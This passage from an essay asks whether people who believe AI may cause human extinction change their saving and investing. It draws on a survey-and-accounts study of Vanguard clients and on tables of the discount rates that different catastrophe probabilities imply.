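An investor who changes her mind about share prices can act within minutes, and the subject involves no horror or philosophical puzzles. Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019), in *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, studied clients of the investment company Vanguard, who held more than half a million dollars there on average. Between February 2017 and June 2020, the clients gave 46,419 responses to a survey about future returns. The researchers matched the responses to the clients' accounts, so they didn't have to rely on what people said they owned.

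Clients who expected higher returns did hold more shares, but only slightly more. An additional percentage point of expected return went with 0.7 percentage points more of the portfolio in shares. In the standard model, due to the economist Robert Merton, an investor should put into shares the fraction

(*μ* − *r*)/(*γσ*²),

where *μ* is the expected return on shares, *r* is the return on a safe investment, *γ* is the investor's risk aversion and *σ* measures how much share returns vary. With *γ* = 4 and *σ* = 20%, one more point of expected return should raise the fraction by 6.25 percentage points. A client with $500,000 who raised her forecast from 4% to 8% should therefore move $125,000 into shares. Going by the average in the data, she would have only about $14,000 more in them.

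Giglio and colleagues showed that random errors in the survey answers don't explain most of this weak response. Clients who were confident in their beliefs, watched their accounts, traded often and had a tax-advantaged account responded to their forecasts about three times as strongly as the average, which is close to what simple models imply. A change in a client's forecast barely predicted when they would trade, but when they did trade, it helped predict whether they bought or sold, and how much.

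Most of these clients had no obvious reason to misstate their forecasts, so a weak link between people's stated beliefs and their financial choices is normal even among honest people. If AI pessimists responded a tenth as strongly as is optimal in the two-period model, someone who put the chance of extinction at 50% would save about 48% of her wealth instead of 50%, a difference too small for anyone to notice. The comparison is only suggestive, because a share forecast matters less to most people than their children's survival. It is also a better excuse for someone with a passing worry than for a confident campaigner who thinks about AI all day.

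### Where belief about AI would show

Repeating the Camping experiment with AI pessimists would reveal almost nothing. The table shows how much extra money a selfish person would demand for waiting, beyond what ordinary impatience requires, if the risk is the same each year and a dollar is always worth the same to her.

| Chance of extinction | Payment after four weeks | Payment after one year | Payment after ten years |
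|---|---|---|---|
| 10% within ten years | 0.1% more | 1% more | 11% more |
| 50% within ten years | 0.5% more | 7% more | Twice as much |
| 99% within ten years | 4% more | 58% more | 100 times as much |

Someone who would otherwise accept $7 in four weeks would want about $7.04 if she put the chance of extinction within ten years at 50%. Bloom's professor, who put the chance at 99%, would want only about $7.25. The Adventists' cutoffs varied by far more than these increases. Camping's followers stood out because they expected the world to end before the payment date, and hardly any forecast of AI catastrophe is that precise. Delaying the payment by ten years would reveal much more, but volunteers would have to trust the researchers to pay in 2036.

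People who worry about AI are also rarely as sure as Camping's followers or someone with a genetic test result. Human extinction has never happened and can happen only once, and Growiec and Prettner call beliefs about its likelihood highly speculative. Vanguard's clients acted less on forecasts they were unsure of. If people who worry about AI do the same, someone who admits that her 50% estimate of catastrophe is a guess will probably change her saving less than a patient whose doctor gives the same odds.

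Researchers could give AI pessimists privacy much more easily than certainty about a catastrophe or a date for it. Most of what is known about these pessimists' finances comes from interviews, blog posts and announced bets, all of which have an audience. Researchers could avoid this problem by using anonymous payroll records.

The timing of a decision also matters. Camping's followers had to choose on the spot, and the choice took only a few minutes. Someone who wants to cut her pension contributions has to find the form and may have to persuade a spouse. Vanguard's clients acted on their beliefs mainly when they were already trading, so the best place to look for the effects of beliefs about AI is in decisions people have to make anyway, such as choosing a contribution rate at a new job. A researcher who gives a high probability of AI catastrophe but hasn't changed her contributions since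 2019 may not have got around to it. If she starts a new job and chooses to pay in far more than her employer will match, inertia doesn't explain her choice, and a critic could reasonably ask why she made it.
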